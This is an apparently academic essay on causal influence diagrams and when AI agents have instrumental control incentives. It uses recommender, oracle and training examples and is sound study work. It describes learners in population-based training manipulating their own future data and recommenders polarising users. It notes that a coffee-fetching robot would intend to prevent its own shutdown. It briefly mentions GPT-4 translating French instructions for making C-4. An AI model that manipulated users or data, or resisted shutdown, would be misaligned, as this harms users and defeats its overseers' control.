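Those models differed in their mix of lawns. A lawn can follow one of four rules: always healthy, never healthy, healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, or healthy exactly when it is off. Similarly, every variable other than the decision has a finite list of possible rules for setting its value from its parents' values. The variable's noise determines which rule applies. The parameters are the probabilities of the rules and the payoffs that the utility nodes can take. Any structural causal influence model can be written in this form. The graph and the number of possible values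 for each variable stay fixed, and every variable has at least two.

Now take a graph with a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node.

1. Choose a context c, a decision d₀ and an alternative decision d. Suppose that the agent chooses d₀ in context c. Let F be the probability of c multiplied by the difference E[U_{X_d} | c] − E[U | c]. If F is not zero, the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its utility in that context.
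2. F is a polynomial in the parameters. Once the noise has picked a rule for every variable, U and U_{X_d} are both just sums of payoffs. F adds up the differences between them, each multiplied by the probabilities of the rules involved.
3. F is not zero everywhere. The copying chain from the completeness proof gives a model in which F is not zero, if the observations always equal c and the first variable after D takes different values under d₀ and d.
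4. F is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many contexts, pairs of decisions and variables, so in almost every model F is nonzero for all of them at once.

The definition of the incentive also refers to optimal policies, which might randomise between tied decisions. When X is the decision itself, F compares the expected utility of d₀ with that of d, so no two decisions tie if F is nonzero in that case too. In almost every model, the agent therefore has exactly one best decision in each context, and by step 4 its effect on X matters whichever decision that is.

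In almost every model compatible with the graph, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on every variable that lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. In the recommender, suppose neutral posts polarise a user with probability p and polarising posts with probability q. The effect through opinion is then k(q − p), up to sign, so the incentive disappears only if k = 0 or p = q.

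### Why the argument fails for information

Consider an agent that reads a sensor W before it makes a decision D. The sensor depends on a hidden state S, and the utility U depends on S and D, so the graph has the arrows S → W → D → U and S → U. This graph admits value of information for W, a positive value of control over W, and a response incentive on W. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
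|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D = 0 | 1 | 2 |

D = 1 is better in both states, so no sensor reading can change the best decision. The agent would gain nothing from even a perfect sensor, or from improving a bad one, so the model has none of the three incentives.

Small changes to the numbers don't bring the incentives back. If each payoff rose or fell by less than 1, D = 1 would still give more than 3 and D = 0 less than 3. The probability of S and the accuracy of the sensor could change by any amount without restoring the incentives. So the exceptions fill a region with positive volume, unlike the diagonal in Meek's case.

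The region can be large. Suppose we draw the four payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution. D = 1 is then the better decision in each state with probability 1/2, independently of the other state. The same decision is therefore better in both states in half of all draws, and a perfect sensor is worthless in those models.

Meek's result still holds here. Given D = 1, the expected utility lies between 4 and 5 and depends on the sensor's reading, unless the sensor is useless. But value of information is the difference between two maxima: the best expected utility with the sensor and the best without it. Where D = 1 is the best choice whatever the reading, both maxima equal the expected utility of always choosing D = 1, so their difference is zero. Unlike a single polynomial, this difference can be zero over a whole region without being zero everywhere, because a maximum switches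 from one polynomial to another as the parameters change.

The 2019 intervention incentive is present in almost every model if a directed path from X to a utility node avoids the decision, because noise will sometimes give X a value that is not the best one, and an agent with control over X could correct this. If every directed path from X to a utility node runs through the decision, as for the sensor, the agent can gain only from better information, and there is no result showing that the incentive is present in almost every model. This problem does not arise for instrumental control incentives in graphs with one decision, because X is then never upstream of a decision that could ignore it.

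### Present but tiny

The models in which an effect is exactly zero form a set of measure zero, but models in which it is close to zero are much more common. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) measured how common they are among linear models with normally distributed noise.

In a model with three variables, X₁ influences X₃ directly with strength a₁₃ and through X₂ with strength a₁₂a₂₃. These effects cancel when a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0. If each strength can be anything from −1 to 1, the possible models form a cube, and the models with cancellation form a curved surface inside it. The surface has no volume, but a thin layer around it does. In that layer, X₁ and X₃ are so weakly correlated that a limited amount of data may not reveal the correlation.

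Uhler and colleagues asked how much of the cube such layers fill in larger graphs. Let λ be the size below which a correlation counts as too weak. In a tree-shaped graph with p variables, at least one of the correlations that the graph permits is too weak in a share of models no smaller than

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

For λ = 0.01, this is about 9% with ten variables and 63% with a hundred. Extra arrows increase the figure because they create more ways for effects to cancel. If the ten variables form a ring instead of a tree, which takes only one more arrow, the corresponding bound is 37%.

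These figures count every correlation in the graph, including correlations given other variables, so they don't measure incentives. A linear chain of five arrows from D to U allows a similar calculation for incentives. The effect of D on U is the product of the five arrows' strengths. If each strength is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the product has an absolute value below 0.01 in about 51% of models. In almost all of those models, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on every variable in the chain, but changing the decision by one unit changes the utility by less than 0.01.

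A perfect optimiser would act on such a difference if nothing else separated its options, but a system that learns by trial and error might never detect it. If utility varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1, the system needs about 10,000 trials of an option to bring the standard error of that option's average utility down to 0.01. Similarly, Meek thought the interesting problems in learning graphs from data came from near violations of faithfulness.

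### Exact zeros in designed systems

Applying a result about "almost every" model to a real system also assumes that the system's parameters come from a smooth distribution, as they might in nature, but designers often choose them exactly. For example, a program that always returns the sum of its inputs has a probability table that contains only zeros and ones, and all such tables together have measure zero. The result therefore needn't apply to a system with such a component.

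Effects that cancel exactly are one example. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) lists cancellation along several causal paths as a way for faithfulness to fail. In nature this would be a coincidence, but people can arrange it by contract. Suppose that software plans delivery routes to maximise profit. The short route uses 30 worth of fuel and the long route uses 50. The client pays a fee of 100 and refunds a share r of the fuel, so

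profit = 100 − fuel + r × fuel.

Fuel affects profit along two paths, one through the firm's costs and one through the refund. If the software chose the short route but used as much fuel as on the long one, profit would change by 20(r − 1). If r were drawn at random, it would almost never be exactly 1. But a contract that refunds fuel at cost sets r = 1, so the software has no instrumental control incentive on fuel, even though the graph allows one.

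| Refund r | Profit, short route | Profit, long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98.5 | 97.5 | Short |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 1.05 | 101.5 | 102.5 | Long |

A small error in the refund brings the incentive back, and the software then saves or wastes fuel depending on the direction of the error.

When one effect in a model is exactly zero, an incentive can also be absent for a whole range of values of the model's other numbers. In the example with three posts, the user's opinion had no effect on clicks on the second post. While that is true, the recommender has no incentive on opinion whenever the second post gets at least as many clicks as the others. This is consistent with the result about almost every model, because with randomly drawn numbers, opinion would affect clicks on the second post at least slightly.

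An analyst who knows some of the functions can hold them fixed and repeat the polynomial argument. For a given context, decision and alternative, the effect through X is then either zero for all values of the remaining parameters or nonzero for almost all of them.

### The counterfactual oracle in one graph

The counterfactual oracle uses exact zeros to avoid an incentive. A coin flip decides whether people read each answer. If they do, the reward is fixed at 0; otherwise, a machine scores the answer.

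An example with invented numbers shows how the oracle differs from an ordinary question-answering system. Suppose each is asked whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. The probability of bankruptcy is 0.3 if people see no prediction or read the answer "solvent". If they read "bankrupt", investors withdraw and the probability rises to 0.8. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose also that people read nine in ten of the oracle's answers.

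| | Expected reward for "bankrupt" | Expected reward for "solvent" | Best answer | Best answer, but with the world as after the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 0.6 | 0.4 | "Bankrupt" | −0.4 |
| Oracle, when people read the answer | 0 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| Oracle, when nobody reads the answer | −0.4 | 0.4 | "Solvent" | 0.4 |
| Oracle, over both outcomes of the coin | −0.04 | 0.04 | "Solvent" | 0.04 |

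The ordinary system predicts bankruptcy because predicting bankruptcy helps to cause it. If the company behaved as it would after the other answer, the expected reward would fall from 0.6 to −0.4, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. The oracle has no such incentive, whichever way the coin lands.

Now draw the oracle as a single graph that includes the coin. The graph needs an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because people sometimes read the answer. It also needs an arrow from the state of the world to the reward, because the machine sometimes scores the answer. Together these make the path

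answer → state of the world → reward,

so the criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. But the two arrows are never active at the same time. When people read the answer, the state of the world has no effect on the reward. When nobody reads it, the answer has no effect on the state of the world. The graph has no way to show this, since it contains an arrow wherever there is an influence under any condition at all.

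Everitt and colleagues noted this weakness in 2019, writing that influence diagrams are not ideal when the outcome of one node determines the structure of another part of the graph. Decision trees and game trees are more flexible but take up more space. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that causal relationships that change are hard to express in causal diagrams.

By the result above, almost every model with this graph has the incentive. The oracle is an exception that its designer built on purpose, and the exception lasts only as long as both zeros are exact. Suppose that answers which people read earn a fraction r of the normal reward instead of nothing, and that a fraction s of the supposedly unread answers leak out. For an oracle that answers "solvent", the effect through the state of the world is then

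−(0.9r + 0.1s),

which is zero only if r and s are both zero.

If there are no leaks and the oracle can't see how the coin landed, the incentive changes its answer to "bankrupt" only when r is above 0.44. If the oracle can see the coin, then whenever people are going to read the answer, "bankrupt" earns 0.6r and "solvent" earns 0.4r, so any positive r makes the self-fulfilling answer the better one. Even when r is 0, an oracle that sees the coin has no reason to be accurate when people will read its answer, because all answers then earn the same. An oracle that can't see the coin has to give the same answer either way, so when r is 0 it gives the one that does best when nobody reads it.

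Carey groups self-fulfilling predictions with the recommender's influence on opinions, and writes that the proposed solution to both is to fix the sensitive variable's value when calculating the agent's objective. This required a simulation or further assumptions for the recommender, but the oracle's designer can do it by experiment. When nobody reads the answer, the scoring machine receives it while the rest of the world proceeds as if the system had said nothing. This is close to giving the agent two copies of its decision, as in the earlier illustration of the nested counterfactual. The drawback is that no answer can both be useful to people and earn a reward.

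### One graph for each mode

The 2019 paper uses a separate graph for each outcome of the coin, which avoids the misleading path. Each graph lacks one of the path's two arrows, so the criterion for instrumental control incentives rules out the incentive in both.

The two separate results together cover the whole system, even though it has a single policy and may not know which graph applies. The soundness proof established that U_{X_d} = U for every individual setting of the noise. Each setting fixes how the coin lands, so it belongs to exactly one of the two graphs, and the equality holds there. The equality therefore holds for every setting in the full model, and the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, whether or not it can see the coin.

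The analyst has to know two facts that the single graph leaves out: the reward is constant when people read the answer, and nobody acts on an answer they have not read. The other numbers, such as the probabilities of bankruptcy, don't matter.

This method works only if the agent's decision cannot affect which graph applies. Suppose the operators replace the coin with a rule: they read only answers that predict bankruptcy. If the agent answers "solvent", nobody reads the answer and the machine scores it, for an expected reward of 0.4. If the agent had answered "bankrupt", people would have read the answer, and the company would have failed with probability 0.8. The nested counterfactual combines the scoring that follows "solvent" with the state of the world that follows "bankrupt", which gives an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Because this differs from 0.4, the incentive is present again,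 although neither graph shows it.

Separate graphs also become impractical when a system has many such switches. Each two-position switch can double the number of graphs, so ten independent switches give 1,024. The analyst has to check every combination that can occur, because a complete path in any one of them makes the incentive possible for the whole system.

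## What the guarantee assumes about the graph and the agent

When a rule replaced the coin, the oracle's two graphs left out a real influence, and the criterion missed an incentive. The same can happen with any graph that omits a real influence, because the theorem covers only models that are compatible with the graph.

### Superfluous and missing arrows

If an analyst draws too many arrows, the real system is still compatible with the graph, because a function may ignore any of its inputs. So if the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on X in that graph, the real system doesn't have one. Extra arrows can only cause false alarms, by completing paths that the real system doesn't have.

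A missing arrow is more dangerous. The soundness proof relies on calculating X without the decision, or the utility without X, and this works only if certain arrows are really absent. In the heating example, the criterion rules out an incentive on the gas bill because the bill does not affect comfort. But suppose a smart meter shows the running bill, and the staff turn down the radiators when it climbs. The real graph then has the path

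heating setting → boiler output → gas bill → room temperature → comfort,

and the all-clear was false.

An analyst can check how fragile such a result is. A single missing arrow could overturn this one only if it ran from the gas bill to room temperature or to comfort, because any other arrow out of the bill would form a loop. The result for the outdoor temperature is safer because the controller reads that temperature before it chooses a setting, so the setting cannot affect it, whatever else the analyst has forgotten.

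Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that analysts who are unsure of the structure could repeat the analysis for several possible graphs. For instrumental control incentives, an analyst can instead put all the doubtful arrows into one graph, because any incentive the criterion rules out there is also ruled out in every graph made by removing some of those arrows. The analyst needs several graphs only if the doubtful arrows would form a loop, for example when nobody knows which of two variables affects the other.

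The 2019 criterion is less robust, because an extra arrow into the decision can make it wrongly rule out an incentive. Suppose an analyst of the fitness tracker wrongly believes that the system can observe physical activity directly. Given physical activity, the step count is a nonrequisite observation, so the criterion rules out any value in controlling the step count or the firmware. But the real system observes only the step count, so it would benefit from better firmware.

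### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Records of what a system did and what happened next are not enough to find the missing arrows. Everitt and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the pair of diagrams in which X copies the decision. In the simplest version, D, X and U are each 0 or 1, and X = D. Either U = X, which gives the graph D → X → U, or U = D, which gives arrows from D to both X and U.

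| | D | X | U if U = X | U if U = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent chooses 0, someone else sets X to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1, someone else sets X to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every policy, even a randomised one, produces only the first two rows, so no amount of data about policies and their outcomes can show which model is right. But the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X only in the first model.

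The problem remains even if X matches D only nine times in ten. In one model, U still equals X. In another, no arrow runs from X to U, but a hidden variable makes both depart from D on the same occasions. The two models again produce identical records. A real recommender's data could be ambiguous in the same way. If polarised users click more than others who saw the same posts, polarisation may cause the clicks, or restless people may be more prone to both. Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

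This is why the theorems need a stronger notion of causality than the one common in decision analysis. Shachter and Heckerman call an influence diagram causal if it meets two conditions:

- If no directed path leads from the decisions to a variable, the decisions do not affect it.
- If every directed path from the decisions to a variable passes through a set of variables Y, the decisions cannot affect that variable without also changing something in Y.

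Suppose that U in fact equals X. The graph with arrows from D to X and from D to U still meets both conditions, although it lacks the arrow from X to U. Both conditions concern only what happens when the decision D changes, and a change in D always changes X and U together.

Adding a second decision, which either sets X or leaves it alone, can repair the weaker notion. U responds to this new decision, but the faulty graph has no path from the decision to U, so the graph now fails the first condition. Everitt and colleagues note that adding such a decision for every variable makes a diagram fully causal. They also give a second pair of diagrams, which differ in the direction of an arrow between two variables that the decision does not affect. Both diagrams satisfy Shachter and Heckerman's conditions, but only one allows the agent to gain from controlling the variable in question.

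### Where the arrows come from

In their 2021 discussion, Everitt and colleagues accept that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but reply that these often follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is most convincing for arrows into the utility. A programmer who writes the code that calculates predicted clicks can list everything it reads, and nothing else can have an arrow into that node. The reply is less convincing further upstream. If the code reads a user model, the programmer still has to find out what can change that model, and the answer may involve people rather than code.

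Arrows that nobody designed can instead be found by experiment. *Discovering Agents* describes a procedure that tests one possible arrow at a time. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets W to different values, and checks whether the probabilities for V change. If they change for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. In the table above, fixing D at 0 and moving X from 0 to 1 distinguishes the two models.

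Testing every arrow exhaustively with this method takes 5,120 different experiments for ten variables that can each be 0 or 1, and the experimenter has to repeat each one often enough to estimate a probability. *Discovering Agents* mentions faster methods, but they usually need further assumptions.

Experiments are also better at finding arrows than at ruling them out, because one clear effect proves that an arrow exists, while finding no effect shows only that any effect is small. The guarantee that there is no incentive depends on arrows being absent, which experiments cannot confirm exactly. But a measured limit on an effect can still be useful. If X can affect the utility only directly, and never shifts expected utility by more than 0.01 when everything else stays fixed, then the two sides of the inequality that defines the incentive differ by at most 0.01.

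The labels on the nodes are assumptions too, since a graph with the wrong utility node can rule out the wrong variables. *Discovering Agents* proposes to find the labels by changing how a variable works and seeing whether the agent adapts. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up where it intended with probability only 0.25, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change will switch, which shows that its direction is a decision. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese and that the cheese is the utility.

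The paper proves that its method recovers the correct graph and labels under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way, which is realistic for a simulation but not for the opinions of real users.

### Which variables to draw

Even a graph with no wrong arrows can mislead if its variables are too coarse. Suppose each user's opinion is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a platform records only whether the user leans left or right. Polarising posts move a user from −1 to −2 or from 1 to 2, but never across the middle. A user with a mild opinion clicks 4 times a week, and one with a strong opinion clicks 6 times.

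The graph with the recorded variable has no arrow from the posts to the user's leaning, because the posts never change that leaning. The criterion correctly rules out an instrumental control incentive on leaning. But polarising posts get two extra clicks only because they strengthen opinions, and this graph includes that effect in a direct arrow from posts to clicks. An analyst who takes "leaning" to mean "opinion" would conclude that the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions. The graph with the four-valued variable shows the path posts → opinion → clicks.

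Coarse variables can also cause false alarms. Suppose the posts affect users' opinions, but only users' ages affect the predicted clicks. If the analyst merges opinion and age into a single "user profile" variable, the graph has a path from the posts through the profile to the predicted clicks, even though the posts do not affect the predicted clicks.

The criterion gives no result for a variable the analyst leaves out. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a system upgrade that improves quality by fixing bugs but may also introduce new ones. An analyst who omits the new bugs should draw an arrow directly from the upgrade to quality. Otherwise the graph implies that the upgrade affects quality only through the bugs it fixes. Replacing an omitted variable with arrows from each of its parents to each of its children preserves every directed path between the remaining variables, so the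 results for those variables don't change.

Adding detail to a causal graph does not always make it safer to rely on. *Discovering Agents* discusses a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's objective is to make its prediction match the reward.

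An actor-critic system as a whole tries to get rewards. If a different action started to earn more, the critic would learn to predict this, and the actor would switch. But a graph can also treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as a simple mechanism, which seems reasonable. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's prediction to its objective, so the criterion rules out an incentive on both. Paul Christiano raised this example in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. According to the paper, a graph this detailed needs two agents, so the single-agent theorem doesn't apply to it. A coarser graph that omits some internal variables and treats the system as a single agent does show the incentives on the state and the reward.

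*Discovering Agents* also advises modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and set. It further requires the variables to be logically independent. Total clicks and clicks on political posts are not, because nobody can set the first to 3 and the second to 5. A user's opinion is a harder case, because it is unclear what it would mean to set it while leaving everything else about the user unchanged. Heckerman and Shachter raised a similar objection in 1995, arguing that interventions such as changing a person's sex have no clear meaning.

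### Paths that training adds

Designers may fully understand an objective and still leave a path out of the graph, because training can select for something that isn't in the objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using small tests in which a system can do better later by changing the data it will receive.

In one test, a system predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the total squared error. Both numbers have an average of 0, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes the variance of the first number from the next round's. If both variances are 1, always predicting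 0 for both numbers gives an expected loss of 2 per round, while always predicting just above 0.5 for the second number and 0 for the first gives about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the predictions to reduce only the current error. The diagram for that objective has an arrow from the prediction to the next round's data but no arrow from that data to the utility, so the criterion rules out an incentive to control the next round's data. In the experiments, systems trained this way behaved as intended.

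Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but many of the systems now manipulated their future data. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 gets easier data, has a lower error when the comparison comes, and is more likely to be copied. The training process as a whole therefore has the path

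prediction → next round's data → later error → which learners get copied.

The effect was similar in a simulated recommender. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and changed the user base more at the same level of performance. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that this kind of selection can exploit such an effect, but it doesn't show how strongly real users respond. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

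In all these experiments, the theorem's result for the one-round objective was correct, but that objective no longer described what the training selected for. To predict a trained system's behaviour, an analyst has to draw the utility node for the whole training process, including any step that compares finished systems and keeps the best.

*Discovering Agents* warns that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no function in the causal model, apart from the agent's policy, would change when another variable's function changed. A user model that designers fit to past clicks violates this condition, because it would change if users' clicking behavior changed.

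### Agents that are not optimal

The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to optimal policies, but few real systems are optimal. Carey and colleagues assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues conceded that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but argued that systems approach it as they become more intelligent, so the assumption indicates what an agent is striving towards.

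That reply helps more with future systems than with one whose training stopped early. In the three-post example, there is no incentive on opinion if the second post gets slightly more clicks than the first, but a recommender that found the first post early and stopped exploring would still get all its clicks by changing opinions. This problem doesn't arise when the graph rules out an incentive, because the soundness proof covers every policy.

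### Agents with false beliefs

An agent acts on the world as it understands it. Suppose engineers train the heating controller in the office with the smart meter. A high setting there gives a comfort of 4, because the staff see the bill and turn down the radiators, and a low setting gives 5. The engineers then install the controller in a building where nobody sees the bill, so a high setting would give 8 and a low one still gives 5. If the controller learns nothing new, it will keep choosing the low setting. The criterion rightly rules out an incentive on the bill in the new building, because the bill has no effect on comfort there, but the controller still chooses the low setting because of the effect the bill had in the office.

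To predict such behaviour, one would apply the criterion to the graph the agent believes in. For a system that no longer learns, this is roughly the graph of its training environment. *Discovering Agents* similarly argues that the agent is usually the training process and not the finished policy, because the policy would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that incentives often depend as much on beliefs as on reality. They suggested extending the analysis to Gal and Pfeffer's (2008) networks of influence diagrams, which represent agents' beliefs explicitly.

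### Agents that do not reason causally

The 2019 paper also points out that these diagrams assume causal decision theory, according to which an agent should judge a decision only by what it causes. Some agents also treat their decisions as evidence. Suppose two shops run identical copies of a pricing program, and each copy chooses a high or a low price without seeing the other's choice.

| Profit of the first shop | Other shop's price is high | Other shop's price is low |
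|---|---|---|
| High price | 10 | 2 |
| Low price | 12 | 5 |

The first program's choice does not affect the second's, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the other shop's price. A program that reasons causally chooses the low price, which earns more in either column. But a program that treats its own choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same price. It compares earning 10 at the high price with earning 5 at the low price, and chooses the high price because of what that choice indicates about the other shop.

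Learning systems can behave like this without reasoning about it. In another test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round but makes the next round worse. The agent's objective was only the current reward, and the previous move is already fixed, so it should always defect. Yet some agents trained by Q-learning learned to cooperate. A likely reason is that Q-learning records how much reward has tended to follow each action, so when an agent cooperates several times in a row, it records high rewards for cooperation that were due to the previous move.

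Everitt and colleagues offered no criterion for agents of this kind but thought someone could develop a separate theory of incentives for them.

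## Other concepts with the same path condition, and problems with several decisions

Even if the graph is right and the agent reasons causally, a directed path from the decision through X to a utility can mean more than one thing. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally. They prove that a graph allows an agent to intentionally cause an outcome of X exactly when it allows an instrumental control incentive on X.

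### Causing an outcome intentionally

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

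The exact definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. Take a set of variables Y and, for each of them, some settings of the noise. In those settings, fix the variable at the value it has under π, and let U_{Y_π} be the resulting utility. The agent intends the fixed outcomes if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

and no smaller choice of variables and settings would satisfy the inequality. The second requirement excludes side effects: fixing the money is enough to make not starting the fire as good for Bob, so the smallest set has no room for Alice's car. The definition uses sets because several reasons may be sufficient only in combination, as for someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax.

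The right-hand side is a nested counterfactual in which the agent follows another policy while Y takes the value it would have under the actual policy. The definition of an instrumental control incentive does the reverse, keeping the agent's actual decision and giving X the value it would have under another decision.

The model also represents the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because he believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people.

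The criterion is:

**A graph with a single decision D allows the agent to cause an outcome of X intentionally if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node.**

To prove soundness, suppose the path is missing. Then, as in the proof for instrumental control incentives, fixing X cannot change total utility. Removing X from Y therefore doesn't affect the inequality, so no smallest set contains X.

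A chain of variables that copy D is enough to prove that the criterion is complete. The policy D = 1 gets a utility of 1 and the alternative D = 0 gets 0, but fixing any variable on the chain at 1 also gives the alternative a utility of 1. The agent therefore intends every step of the chain. Similarly, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the machine and, if someone might switch it off first, to prevent that.

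### Models in which the two notions differ

In Ward and colleagues' informal description, intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether changing the agent's effect on the variable would make optimal policies perform better or worse.

At k = 1, the recommender shows neutral posts and has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But it does not intend the opinions its users end up with. If those opinions were guaranteed whichever posts it showed, polarising posts would get only 4.1 clicks, compared with 5.1 for neutral ones, so the recommender would still prefer neutral posts.

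At k = 4, the recommender shows polarising posts and gets 6.4 clicks. If users were going to become just as polarised anyway, neutral posts would get 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 clicks, so it intends to polarise its users. More exactly, it intends to polarise the five in ten who change only because of the posts, but not the one in ten who would have become polarised anyway.

There can also be intent without an instrumental control incentive. In the example with three posts, there is no such incentive on the user's opinion, because the second post gets a click whatever the opinion is. But suppose the recommender shows the first post, which gets its click by changing the opinion, and we compare this with showing the third, which gets none. If the opinion were going to change anyway, the third post would get a click too, so the recommender intends to change the opinion.

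| Model | What the recommender shows | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Intends the resulting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Neutral posts | Yes | No |
| k = 4 | Polarising posts | Yes | Yes |
| Three posts | The post that changes opinion | No | Yes |

All these models have the same graph, with the path posts → opinion → clicks and a direct arrow from posts to clicks. An analyst therefore cannot determine from the graph alone which of the two notions applies.

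Ward and colleagues ask whether the alternative policy would do as well as the actual policy if it were given the actual policy's effect on X. Carey calls this *additive* intent and adds *subtractive* intent, which depends on whether the actual policy would lose its advantage if it were given the alternative's effect on X. The subtractive form is closer to an instrumental control incentive, which requires only that utility change. Carey proves the same path criterion for both forms.

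The additive and subtractive forms of intent can give different results. Suppose a baker's decision to bake both heats the oven and puts the dough in, and bread requires both. If the graph has a node for the oven but none for the dough, she has no additive intent to heat the oven, because a hot oven would not produce bread if she decided not to bake. If the graph also has a node for the dough, she does have additive intent, because with the oven hot and the dough inside, deciding not to bake would be just as good. She has subtractive intent in both graphs, because a cold oven means no bread. Whether an agent has additive intent can therefore depend on which other variables the analyst includes.

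An analyst who can experiment on the system can learn more than the graph shows. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran to the end when the experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin within reach.

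The test's results are harder to interpret when the system is a language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have helped the model detect what the text was about. A verbal guarantee can change the information a system has as well as what it still has to achieve.

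### Control over several variables at once

Carey and colleagues, who first released their paper in January 2020, have expanded it into a journal-length version called *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, dated June 2025. Carey's thesis of June 2024 contains the paper as a chapter, with a revised definition that covers a set of variables **W** instead of a single X. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on **W** in context c if, for all optimal policies π\*,

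E_π\*[U_{**W**_d} | c] ≠ E_π\*[U | c].

All the variables in **W** simultaneously take the values they would have had under d. The wording is otherwise the same as in 2021 and still does not specify whether d may vary with the policy.

The extension matters when an agent has more than one sufficient means. Suppose an advertisement persuades both members of a couple to buy a sofa, and either of them would have bought it alone. The shop would still have made the sale if the advertisement had failed to persuade one of them, so it has no incentive on either person's opinion separately. But it has an incentive on the two opinions together, because it would have lost the sale if the advertisement had persuaded neither. An analyst who checked one variable at a time would miss this joint incentive, even with a full model.

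Conversely, the courier whose income exactly covers her fuel has an incentive on income and on fuel separately but not on the pair, because the two effects cancel.

A graph admits the incentive on a set of variables **W** if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through at least one member of **W**.

### Side effects

As with the gas bill in the heating example, an agent can have a large influence on a variable even when the path criterion rules out an incentive to control it. Suppose a user's opinion has no effect on clicks, and polarising posts get 6 clicks while neutral posts get 5 because polarising posts are more entertaining. The graph has arrows from posts to opinion and from posts to clicks, but none from opinion to clicks, so the criterion correctly rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The recommender still shows polarising posts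 because they get more clicks, and 60% of users become polarised instead of 10%.

Replying to *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critical forum post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, a co-author of the 2021 paper agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive leads to safe outcomes only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but the beliefs in this example are not.

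Carey and colleagues introduce the *impact incentive* to cover side effects. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a way to measure distance between values of X, and a threshold. The agent has an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the distance between X and its value under the baseline exceeds the threshold in at least one setting of the noise. If the baseline policy in the example is to show neutral posts, and the distance between a polarised and an unpolarised opinion is 1, then the recommender has an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 1, because the only optimal policy changes the opinions of five users in ten by 1.

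**A graph with a single decision admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision.**

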